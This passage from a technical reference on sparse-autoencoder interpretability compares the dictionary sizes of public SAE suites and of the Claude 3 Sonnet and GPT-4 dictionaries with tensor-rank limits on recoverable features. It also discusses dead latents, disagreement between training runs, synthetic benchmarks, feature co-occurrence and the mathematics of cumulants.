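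The successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It provides dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer, and of about a million for four layers of each model. The table below uses the commonly quoted widths for Gemma 3, which have not been checked against a second source, so those rows are less certain than the others.

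The table gives the largest residual-stream dictionary for each model. The limits were calculated for this reference and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The exception is $d^2/6$, which is close to the exact number of directions that third moments can determine.

| Model | Width $d$ | Largest dictionary | $d^{3/2}$ | $d^2/6$ | $d^2$ | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 1,048,576 | 16,191 | 68,267 | 409,600 | all three |
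| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 1,048,576 | 39,100 | 221,184 | 1,327,104 | $d^{3/2}$ and $d^2/6$ |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 92,682 | 699,051 | 4,194,304 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 92,682 | 699,051 | 4,194,304 | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 110,592 | 884,736 | 5,308,416 | $d^{3/2}$ and $d^2/6$ |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 1,048,576 | 129,527 | 1,092,267 | 6,553,600 | $d^{3/2}$ |
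| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 214,562 | 2,140,843 | 12,845,056 | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 1,048,576 | 237,956 | 2,457,600 | 14,745,600 | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 262,144 | 2,796,203 | 16,777,216 | none |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 2,796,203 | 16,777,216 | none |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 366,357 | 4,369,067 | 26,214,400 | none |
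| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1,048,576 | 394,175 | 4,816,896 | 28,901,376 | $d^{3/2}$ |

(The Gemma 2 27B model is missing from the table because its only dictionary has 131,072 latents. That would exceed $d^{3/2}$ only at a width below 2,580, and even the 9B model is wider than that.)

Gemma Scope 2 is the most useful suite here because its largest dictionary has the same size, a million latents, on every model. That is 2.6 times $d^2$ on the smallest model but only 2.7 times $d^{3/2}$ on the largest. On the 4B model, it is 4% below the number that third moments can determine. Whether a dictionary of standard size passes a threshold therefore depends heavily on which model it was trained on, and is little evidence of how many features that model has.

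The 270M model is an extreme case. Known efficient algorithms for fourth moments recover at most a constant times $d^2$ directions, so they probably could not recover a million at this width. The SAE's encoder and decoder also have about 1.3 billion weights in total, roughly five times as many as the language model has parameters (this reference's own calculation). It would be surprising if a model that small used a million separate features at one layer, though nothing rules it out.

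Most SAEs in these suites are much smaller than the largest ones. By this reference's count, the four suites contain about 990 residual-stream SAEs. This counts each combination of model, layer and dictionary size once and ignores copies that differ only in sparsity or instruction tuning. About 270 of the 990 have more than $d^{3/2}$ latents. Nearly two thirds of these come from Gemma Scope 2, whose 256,000-latent dictionaries exceed $d^{3/2}$ on every layer of the four smaller models.

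Many of the 270 dictionaries larger than $d^{3/2}$ exceed it by too little to mean much. The smallest dictionaries on Gemma 3 270M exceed it by 1%, and the 131,072-latent dictionaries in Qwen-Scope exceed it by 41%. The theory does not fix the constant in front of $d^{3/2}$, so these dictionaries could be above or below the actual threshold. Only about 70 of the 990 dictionaries exceed $d^{3/2}$ by more than a factor of three.

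The limits apply to each dictionary separately, so the total number of features in a release can also be misleading. Lieberum and colleagues report more than 30 million learned features, but that is the sum over more than 400 SAEs at different places in the models, and they add that many of the features probably overlap.

### The logarithms that d^{3/2} leaves out

The guarantees for third moments hold only up to logarithmic factors, which can cancel most of the advantage of $d^{3/2}$ over $d$ at the widths of real models. Theorists usually ignore these factors because they grow slowly.

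Suppose a guarantee covers $d^{3/2}$ divided by the square of the natural logarithm of $d$. At a width of 4,096, the logarithm is 8.32 and its square is 69.2, so the limit falls from 262,144 to 3,789. That is fewer directions than the model has dimensions, so Jennrich's algorithm would do better. With this factor, the limit exceeds $d$ only at widths above about 5,500, and at 8,192 it is only 9,132.

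Dividing by a single logarithm lowers the limit less, to 31,516 directions at width 4,096. But the smallest dictionary in Llama Scope has 32,768 latents, so every SAE in that suite would still exceed the limit.

These numbers are this reference's own illustrations, and they are not better estimates than 262,144. Logarithms often appear in a proof because they make it easier, and an algorithm may work well beyond the range in which anyone can prove that it works. But even if a particular dictionary's size is below $d^{3/2}$, a theorem may not cover it. The efficient limit for fourth moments has no logarithm, though it still has an unspecified constant.

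### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, whose width is also unpublished.

When a model's width is unknown, we can still calculate the width at which each limit would equal the dictionary size. If the model is narrower than the width in the table, its dictionary exceeds that limit. The calculation is original to this reference and takes the GPT-4 dictionary size of "16 million" to mean $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216.

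| Dictionary | Latents | Width where $d^{3/2}$ equals it | Width where $d^2/6$ equals it | Width where $d^2$ equals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | 10,321 | 2,508 | 1,024 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | 26,008 | 5,017 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 10,033 | 4,096 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | 104,032 | 14,189 | 5,793 |

For comparison, here are the limits at three round widths. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a width of 12,288, and Llama models with 70 billion parameters have a width of 8,192.

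| Width | $d^{3/2}$ | $d^2/6$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 262,144 | 2,796,203 | 16,777,216 |
| 8,192 | 741,455 | 11,184,811 | 67,108,864 |
| 12,288 | 1,362,140 | 25,165,824 | 150,994,944 |

The largest Sonnet dictionary is the easiest to compare with $d^{3/2}$, and it is probably larger. It would be smaller only if Sonnet's width were above about 104,000, more than eight times that of GPT-3. Public guesses put Sonnet's width at roughly 8,000 to 12,000, and the highest found was 30,000. For the GPT-4 dictionary to be below the threshold, GPT-4's width would have to be more than 65,000, which is also hard to believe.

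Whether the largest Sonnet dictionary exceeds $d^2/6$ depends on the guess for Sonnet's width, $d$. If the width is 8,192 or 12,288, the dictionary's 34 million latents are more than third moments can determine, even with unlimited computing power. If it is 30,000, they are well below the limit. The number of latents is below $d^2$ as long as Sonnet is wider than 5,793, which seems likely, so fourth moments might be able to determine them.

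The smallest Sonnet dictionary is above the $d^{3/2}$ limit if the model's width is 8,192 and below it if the width is 12,288. The three Sonnet dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so they cannot all have the right number of latents.

A literature search up to October 2026 found no published dictionary larger than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which is more than two years old. Researchers have moved to larger models without reporting larger dictionaries. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. That is fewer than the 4 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for each of their smallest dictionaries.

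### Dead latents

Some latents permanently stop activating during training. A latent is live if it activates at least once on a large test sample, and dead otherwise. Dead latents add nothing to the description of the model, so it is better to compare the limits with the number of live latents than with the dictionary size.

Templeton and colleagues tested their latents on 10 million tokens and found that about 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. This left only about 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary. It had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones.

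Counting only the 12 million live latents instead of all 34 million lowers the width at which $d^{3/2}$ equals the number of latents from about 104,000 to about 52,000. Sonnet is surely narrower than both, so this makes no practical difference. For $d^2/6$, the corresponding width falls from 14,189 to about 8,500, which does matter. If Sonnet is as wide as GPT-3, the total number of latents exceeds what third moments can determine, but the number of live latents does not.

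The share of dead latents depends a great deal on how the SAE is trained, so Sonnet may have more than 12 million features to find. Using the same 10-million-token test, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, but only 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. For that dictionary, they started each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a training term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. As a result, the GPT-4 dictionary has about 15.6 million live latents, more than the larger Sonnet dictionary has.

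Newer suites have few dead latents. *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all its SAEs, and He and colleagues say dead latents were rarely an issue in theirs. Counting only live latents would therefore change little for the open models, at least where the developers report the share of dead latents.

The test can also count working latents as dead if they respond to very rare features, which matters for very large dictionaries. A latent that responds to something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million (this reference's own calculation, assuming that occurrences are independent), so it would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly. Some of the 65% may be latents of this kind. The high share of live latents in GPT-4's dictionary suggests that most of the dead ones are failures of training, but the two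 models and dictionaries differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Disagreement between training runs

A live latent does not necessarily match a feature. If it does, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it again, which researchers can test without knowing the true features.

Nelson and colleagues ran the test on Pythia-160M, a small open model with a width of 768. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, each with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active on each token. They then paired the latents of two runs so that the directions matched as well as possible. The average cosine between paired directions was 0.813, an angle of about 36 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the two dictionaries were clearly related but not the same.

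The two runs overlapped less in which latents were active. After pairing, about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given token were active in both. By this report's calculation, that is about 23 of the 40 latents active in each run.

At a width of 768, $d^{3/2}$ is 21,283, five times the number of latents in these SAEs. Exceeding the rank limits therefore doesn't explain why training runs disagree, since they can do so at sizes where the clean formula would allow recovery from third moments if the directions were random.

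Dictionaries disagree partly because most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, so they need two latents, pointing in opposite directions, to describe something that can be positive or negative. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative coefficients, the average cosine rose to 0.873 and the overlap of active latents to 63%. A more powerful encoder then gave the lowest reconstruction error of all, but it reduced the agreement between dictionaries to a cosine of 0.797 and an overlap of 38%.

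Pairs of latents with exactly opposite directions also inflate the count. Since $(-v)^{\otimes 3} = -v^{\otimes 3}$, both latents in a pair contribute multiples of the same rank-one term to a third-moment tensor, and the decomposition can contain that term only once. If a whole dictionary consisted of such pairs, half its size should be compared with the limits. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that often found opposing directions in trained dictionaries, but they don't report what share of latents had an opposite.

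It is less clear what the disagreement implies about the number of features. Many latents could be arbitrary, in which case the dictionary size is too high an estimate. Or each run might find a different selection from a much larger set of real features, in which case the estimate is too low. Comparing many runs would help to separate these possibilities. Latents from different runs should often match exactly or not at all if they are drawn from a larger set of real features, whereas many loose matches would be expected if many latents are arbitrary. McDougall and colleagues released copies with different random seeds for one configuration in each group of SAEs, so researchers could try this on dictionaries well above $d^{3/2}$.

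### Tests with known features

With synthetic data, researchers choose the true directions and can check whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so both settings matched how the data was made. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

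When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The other three types enforce sparsity less strictly and recovered almost none, including the SAE mentioned earlier that found only 3 of the 3,200 features.

The TopK SAE found nearly all of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, where $d^{3/2}$ is 1,000 and third moments can determine at most 1,717 directions. (The comparison is this reference's own.) The limits apply to random directions, so no method that uses only third moments could have found this many. The SAE could because it works with individual activations, each of which contains only about 20 of the features. The number is still below $d^2$, which is 10,000, so the experiment does not show that SAEs can exceed the limit for fourth moments.

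Equal frequencies are unrealistic. In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues gave the features very different frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types only 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, because they learned the most common features and missed the rare ones. In the worst case, only about 220 of the 3,200 features had a matching latent. The dictionary size would still have given the right number of features, but only because the researchers had set it to that number in advance.

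*SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes the task harder by adding correlations and hierarchies between features. According to Shi and colleagues, the benchmark puts 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions and trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents, so even a perfect SAE could match at most a quarter of the features. This is arguably closer to real language models, where the dictionary may be far too small. *SynthSAEBench* also found that some SAEs with more elaborate encoders improve their reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

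These percentages depend on how the researchers generated the data and what they accepted as a match, as Shi and colleagues point out, so none of them is an estimate for real dictionaries.

We cannot make this check on real activations, and the usual measures of quality are a poor substitute. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some components fixed at random values, or with directions kept close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts inside the model, compared with 0.72. If a dictionary of largely random directions scores this well, we cannot use a good score to determine how many of its latents are features.

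Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) raise a different kind of doubt in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, which examines how latents combine. If latents were features, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". SAEs with enough latents behaved this way in a toy model with 70 known features, but in real language models, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's latents. This makes it harder to interpret each latent as a separate component of the activation, though it does not prove that the latents are wrong, because context can change what a model represents about a word.

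### Concepts without a latent

The evidence so far mostly suggests the dictionary size is too high a count. The best evidence against this is that even the largest dictionaries miss some of the information the model has learned.

Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the boroughs of London and tens of streets in many parts of the city. To look for a latent for each borough, they gave the model a prompt about the borough, took the five most active latents on the last token, had the model describe what each one responds to, and asked a person whether any description singled out that borough. In the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

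Common concepts were much more likely to have a latent than rare ones. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. They estimated from this that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

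Applying the rule converts the rank limits into concept frequencies (these figures are this reference's own extrapolation). At a width of 4,096, a dictionary with $d^{3/2}$ live latents would tend to cover concepts that occur at least once in about 262,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. A dictionary with $d^2$ live latents would tend to cover concepts that occur at least once in about 17 million tokens. A billion live latents would exceed $d^2$ at any width below about 31,600 and $d^{3/2}$ at any width below a million.

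A dictionary with a billion latents might represent fewer than a billion features. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can represent a rare concept by combining common ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, so the model does not need a separate direction for it. A larger SAE might still add a latent for New York City, because it could then describe the same activation with one latent instead of two. Dictionaries also grow partly because one latent splits into several more specific ones.

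It is also unclear whether the rule describes the language model or the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained both on very similar data, so they could not tell which one's exposure to a concept matters. The synthetic experiments suggest that the SAE is at least partly responsible, since it also missed the rare features there, even though all of them were present. One could separate the two explanations by training SAEs on data in which certain rare concepts are much more common than in the model's training data. If latents for those concepts then appeared in small dictionaries, the rule would be mostly about SAEs.

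Reconstruction errors also suggest that the dictionaries miss information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, and larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, as one would expect if many features were still missing.

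But the error would also fall if there were no features left to find. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for each point in activation space. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent per token, but we would learn nothing about the model's structure from it. So the error may not level off at any dictionary size, in which case we couldn't use it to find the true number of features.

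### Is the number of features quadratic in the width?

One can try to estimate the number of features without using SAEs. When the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries came out, a reader on an online forum wrote that their sizes were surprising, though it made sense to look for many features. Someone replied that theory and experiments on memorisation suggest that a model can memorise a number of things proportional to the square of its width. If Sonnet were about as wide as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has a width of 8,192, the square would be about 67 million, and a dictionary of 34 million features would look reasonable.

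This quadratic limit is compatible with results in which a layer can store exponentially many features in superposition, because those results are about how many directions fit into the space, not how much a model can learn. The motivation for the quadratic limit is that a layer's weight matrices have on the order of $d^2$ entries. If each entry can hold a fixed amount of information, the number of facts the layer can store also grows quadratically.

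The discussion produced two other estimates for a model of that size. Writing down one direction takes 8,192 numbers, so 70 billion parameters are enough for about 8.5 million directions. The second estimate assumes that the model has memorised about 6 billion bits and that each feature accounts for 12 of them, which gives 500 million features. The person who suggested it called it naive and doubted that SAEs would work at that level of sparsity. Someone else replied that models may need fewer memorised bits because they exploit structure in the world, but said that 500 million features might still be reasonable.

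The three estimates differ by a factor of about 60, so the comparison with the rank limits depends on which one is used. At a width of 8,192, third moments can determine about 11.2 million directions, enough for 8.5 million features but not for 67 million. The estimate of 500 million is more than seven times $d^2$, so known efficient methods probably couldn't recover that many features even with fourth moments. All three estimates are far above $d^{3/2}$, which is about 741,000.

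If the number of features grows with the square of the width $d$, its ratio to $d^{3/2}$ grows as $\sqrt d$. With exactly $d^2$ features, an algorithm that recovers $d^{3/2}$ of them would find about 1.6% at a width of 4,096 and 0.9% at 12,288. These figures are optimistic, because no known efficient algorithm can recover $d^{3/2}$ of the directions when $d^2$ are present with equal weight. With fourth moments, however, the efficient limit would grow at the same rate as the number of features, so whether the features stay within it would depend on constants that nobody has measured.

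## When does the number of features equal the rank of a moment tensor?

The comparison so far has assumed that each feature contributes exactly one rank-one term to the moment tensor. This is true of independent features, but features that tend to appear together add further terms, and the decomposition can then contain directions that don't correspond to any feature. The rank limits also assume that all terms have about the same weight, but some features are thousands of times more common than others.

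### Third moments of independent features

Let $w_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, and let $z_j$ be its coefficient on a token minus its average coefficient. The activation minus its mean is then $x = \sum_j z_j w_j$. Multiplying three copies of this sum and averaging over tokens, which $\mathbb{E}$ denotes, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x^{\otimes 3}] = \sum_{i,j,l} \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j z_l]\; w_i \otimes w_j \otimes w_l ,$$

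where $w_i \otimes w_j \otimes w_l$ is the table whose entries multiply one coordinate from each of the three vectors.

With $r$ features the sum has $r^3$ terms, but independence removes all except $r$ of them. Unless the three indices are equal, at least one feature appears in the product only once. Take $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2 z_2]$ as an example. Independence splits it into $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2]$, and $\mathbb{E}[z_2]$ is zero because $z_2$ has its average subtracted. This leaves

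$$\mathbb{E}[x^{\otimes 3}] = \sum_{j} \kappa_j\, w_j^{\otimes 3}, \qquad \kappa_j = \mathbb{E}[z_j^3].$$

The weight $\kappa_j$ is the third cumulant of the feature's coefficient. Cumulants are combinations of moments, and *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) shows that the cumulants of a sum of independent variables are the sums of their cumulants. At order 3, a cumulant is the third moment about the mean, as *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) notes, so subtracting the mean is the only correction needed. The coefficients need not be fully independent. *Tensor Decompositions, State of the Art and Applications* (2009) points out that independence at the order in use is enough, which here involves only products of up to three coefficients.

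If a feature has coefficient $c$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest, its third cumulant is $c^3 p(1-p)(1-2p)$. For a rare feature this is close to $c^3 p$, so the weight is roughly proportional to the feature's frequency and to the cube of its strength.

A feature present on exactly half of all tokens ($p = 0.5$) has a third cumulant of zero, so it adds nothing to the tensor, and the rank is lower than the number of features. This could affect a few very common features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, cites earlier work that found latents active on 10 to 50% of inputs in SAEs for Gemma 2.

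### The Gaussian part of the fourth moments

Subtracting the mean does not remove all the cross terms from the fourth moment. Even when two features are independent, the average of $z_1^2 z_2^2$ is $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2^2]$, which is positive. Every pair of features therefore adds terms in which each direction appears twice. A set of 34 million features has more than 500 trillion pairs.

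Fortunately, these terms depend only on the covariance. Gaussian variables with the same covariance $C$ would have a fourth-moment tensor with entries

$$C_{ij}C_{kl} + C_{ik}C_{jl} + C_{il}C_{jk},$$

and it contains exactly the same pair terms. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* gives the resulting theorem, which it credits to Comon and Jutten. Subtracting the Gaussian tensor leaves the fourth cumulant tensor,

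$$\sum_j \left(\mathbb{E}[z_j^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]^2\right) w_j^{\otimes 4},$$

which again has one term per feature. If the coefficient has variance one, its weight is the excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier its tails are than those of a bell curve.

Without the subtraction, we could infer little about the features from the rank. If the covariance has full rank, the Gaussian part alone has rank at least $d(d+1)/2$, because it has that rank when rearranged as a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix. At a width of 4,096, this lower bound is 8,390,656 terms, regardless of the number of features (this reference's own calculation).

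The subtraction also removes Gaussian noise in the activations and any feature whose coefficient is Gaussian. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that a single Gaussian feature can still be recovered. The fourth cumulant gives the directions of the other features, and the covariance then gives the direction of the Gaussian one.

A feature can also have very different weights in the two tensors. The fourth cumulant of an on/off feature is $c^4 p(1-p)\,[1 - 6p(1-p)]$, which is zero when the feature is on about 21% of the time. The coefficients in this report's first example, present on 20% of tokens, have a third cumulant of 1.5 but a fourth cumulant of 0.25.

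### Two features that often appear together

When features 1 and 2 co-occur, $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2 z_2]$ is no longer zero. The third-moment tensor then contains cross terms built from two copies of $w_1$ and one of $w_2$, or one of $w_1$ and two of $w_2$.

In an example constructed for this report, two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Each is present on 10% of tokens, always with coefficient 1. If they were independent, they would occur together on 1% of tokens. Here they occur together on 5.5%, which makes the correlation between them 0.5.

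Each feature still has a third cumulant of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.072$. The cross terms $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2 z_2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2^2]$ are both 0.036, half as large. For any two on/off features with the same frequency and strength, the cross term divided by a feature's own term equals the correlation between the features.

The four distinct entries of the tensor are therefore 0.072, 0.036, 0.036 and 0.072. There is exactly one way to write this tensor as a sum of two rank-one terms:

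$$0.0682\,(w_1 + 0.382\,w_2)^{\otimes 3} + 0.0682\,(0.382\,w_1 + w_2)^{\otimes 3}.$$

The rank is 2, which matches the number of features, but both directions in the decomposition are wrong. Each is a blend of the true directions, about 21 degrees from the nearest one. A decomposition algorithm would find these blends and fit the tensor perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

A strict hierarchy blends features differently. Suppose that "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, and that both are rare. Ignoring small corrections for the mean, the tensor has one term for the dog direction, weighted by how often non-labrador dogs appear, and one for the sum of the dog and labrador directions, but none for the labrador direction alone.

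With three features, the rank itself can be wrong. Suppose that three rare features are equally common, that each pair has a correlation of 0.3, and that all three are never present together. Their tensor needs at least four rank-one terms. (This reference checked it with the Aronhold invariant, a formula in the tensor's ten distinct entries that gives zero whenever three terms are enough.)

If cross terms are widespread, the tensor may be no simpler than a table of arbitrary numbers. Such a table has rank at least about $d^2/6$, so the exact rank would depend on the width $d$ instead of the number of features. A useful comparison requires treating small cross terms as errors in a tensor that would otherwise have one term per feature, and measuring how large those errors are.

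Some weaker forms of independence still limit cross terms. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* studies variables that are independent between groups but not within them. The cumulants of independent groups add, so cross terms occur only within a group. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that directions are generically identifiable under a range of conditions weaker than independence, but its result recovers a rotation, so it covers at most $d$ features.

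### How often latents co-occur

Since the true features are unknown, researchers measure co-occurrence between latents. They usually use the phi coefficient, the correlation between two on/off variables, which is the same quantity as in the worked case.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large and measured phi for all 209 million pairs of latents on 35 million tokens. The average absolute value was 0.00227. For independent latents and independent tokens, sampling error would give at most about 0.00017 (this reference's own calculation), so the co-occurrence is real but very weak for a typical pair. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked at whole documents instead of tokens and also found little association in most of 100 randomly chosen pairs of latents.

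Weak correlations add up because each latent has 20,479 partners. If all latents in Levinson's SAE are on/off variables with the same frequency and strength, and their directions are perpendicular, the squared entries of the cross terms add up to at least $3 \times 20{,}479 \times 0.00227^2 \approx 0.32$ times those of the latents' own terms. The factor of 3 comes from the three possible orders of the vectors in a cross term. Cross terms of this size would lower the recoverable rank by only about a quarter if they acted as random noise. But 0.32 is a minimum, since a few strongly correlated pairs would raise it, and those pairs also produce the misleading blends.

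Co-occurrence seems to be concentrated in groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) used phi to sort latents into clusters, and a simple classifier could predict a latent's cluster from its direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) measured which of 10,000 common words appear in the same blocks of Wikipedia text. Names of months co-occurred in a cyclic pattern, and words such as "Christmas" co-occurred with the matching months. These are words in long passages rather than features on single tokens, but a feature for December would presumably show a similar pattern of co-occurrence.

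Phi can also be small for two strongly dependent features when one is much rarer than the other. Suppose one feature is present on 10% of tokens and another on one token in 100,000, always together with the common one. Phi is only 0.0095, yet the two cross terms are 72% and 90% as large as the rare feature's own term (this reference's calculation, assuming equal strengths). The average phi in Levinson's SAE therefore does not show that cross terms are negligible for rare features.

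Another difficulty is that SAE training changes how latents co-occur. Dorrell proves that, in an idealised version of SAE training, an optimal dictionary never keeps a latent that is active only while another one is. The dictionary replaces "dog" and "labrador" with categories that exclude each other, such as "labrador" and "other dog". On text like the training data, Dorrell found no violations of the pairwise optimality condition among 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 small SAE. Dorrell did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these tended to be hierarchical. An SAE's latents may therefore look closer to independent than the features do.

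The choice of SAE also has an effect. Levinson lowered the average phi by 7.5% by adding a training penalty on latents that are easy to reconstruct from a small set of shared directions. Bolik and colleagues note that in SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, one latent must switch off whenever another switches on. This alone makes the latents slightly dependent.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied Pythia-160M SAEs with 16,384 latents, 40 of them active on each token. In further tests that varied both numbers, the average pair of latents was active together about as often as $k(k-1)/[m(m-1)]$ predicts, where $k$ is the number of active latents and $m$ is the number in use. With $k = 40$ and $m = 16{,}384$, this is one token in 172,000. Any SAE with exactly $k$ active latents per token must have this average, whether or not its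 latents are independent, so the match is not evidence of independence.

Costa and Tolooshams measured how much single latents and pairs of latents contribute to the average squared length of the reconstructed activation. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, pairs contributed 40 to 50% of the total when signs were ignored, and 15 to 25% after positive and negative contributions cancelled. Pairs that were often strongly active together also tended to point in similar directions. These are second moments without the mean subtracted, so independent latents could produce part of the effect, and the percentages do not translate directly into third-moment cross terms. Still, the results make it hard to justify ignoring interactions between latents.

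*SynthSAEBench* arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in hierarchies, where a child feature can be present only if its parent is. This proportion is an assumption, and nobody has measured it in a language model.

SAEs with enough latents may handle some of these dependencies better than third moments do. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that an SAE with too few latents also learns blends of correlated features. In a toy example with negatively correlated features, however, an SAE with enough latents learned the true directions. Third moments would still give blends in that example, because the blending comes from the cross terms rather than from having too few terms.

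### Features of unequal weight

If the features are independent, the tensor has exactly one term per feature, but the thresholds still assume equal weights or, in Wein's variant, nearly equal ones. The weight of a rare feature is proportional to its frequency, so real weights could easily differ by factors of thousands.

The noise heuristic that gave $d^{3/2}$ extends to this case. All calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own. They assume random directions, an exact tensor and no constants or logarithmic factors. If feature $j$ has weight $\lambda_j$, the clutter in each entry of the tensor has a variance of about $\sum_j \lambda_j^2 / d^3$. An efficient method can then recover feature $i$ when

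$$\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \;\le\; d^{3/2}\, \lambda_i^2 .$$

With $r$ equal weights, this is the familiar condition $r \le d^{3/2}$. When $r$ is larger, no feature satisfies it.

If features are distributed like words, the $j$-th most common has weight $1/j$. The sum of $1/j^2$ is about 1.645, however many features there are. At a width of 8,192, $d^{3/2}$ is 741,455, so a feature passes if $j^2$ is at most $741{,}455/1.645$, which is true of the 671 most common features. The same 671 would pass in a model with a billion features, because the rare ones add almost nothing to the sum.

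Most of the clutter comes from the few most common features. Once an algorithm has recovered the 671 features, it can therefore remove most of the clutter by subtracting their terms from the tensor, and then start again. The remaining squared weights add up to about $1/671$, and the 22,000 most common features now pass. Further rounds raise that number to about 129,000 and then 309,000. After the algorithm removes the first $J$ features, the remaining squared weights add up to about $1/J$, while the next feature has a squared weight of about $1/J^2$. The process therefore stops when $J$ reaches $d^{3/2}$, or about 741,000.

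This requires perfect subtraction. If a recovered direction is off by a fraction $\epsilon$ of its length, the subtraction leaves a remainder about $\sqrt 3\,\epsilon$ times as large as the original term. The squared remainders of all subtracted terms add up to about $4.9\,\epsilon^2$. The remainders stay in the tensor and eventually hide the features still to be found, which get weaker. The next table treats the remainders as random noise and gives every recovered direction the same error.

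| Error in each recovered direction | Features recovered at width 8,192 |
|---|---|
| none | 741,000 |
| 0.1% | 299,000 |
| 1% | 38,000 |
| 10% | 3,900 |

Theorems for equal weights suggest that such errors are serious. In the guarantee of Ma and colleagues, the bound on the squared error of the recovered directions grows in proportion to the error in the input tensor. Remainders from early subtractions are input errors for every later round, and the same remainder is 1,000 times larger relative to a feature with a thousandth of the weight. The faster algorithm by Ding and colleagues has an error of about $d^{-1/4}$ at its threshold, which is 10.5% at this width. But the most common features are much stronger than the clutter, so their estimates should be more accurate, and an algorithm could estimate them again after each round. The last row of the table is therefore probably too pessimistic.

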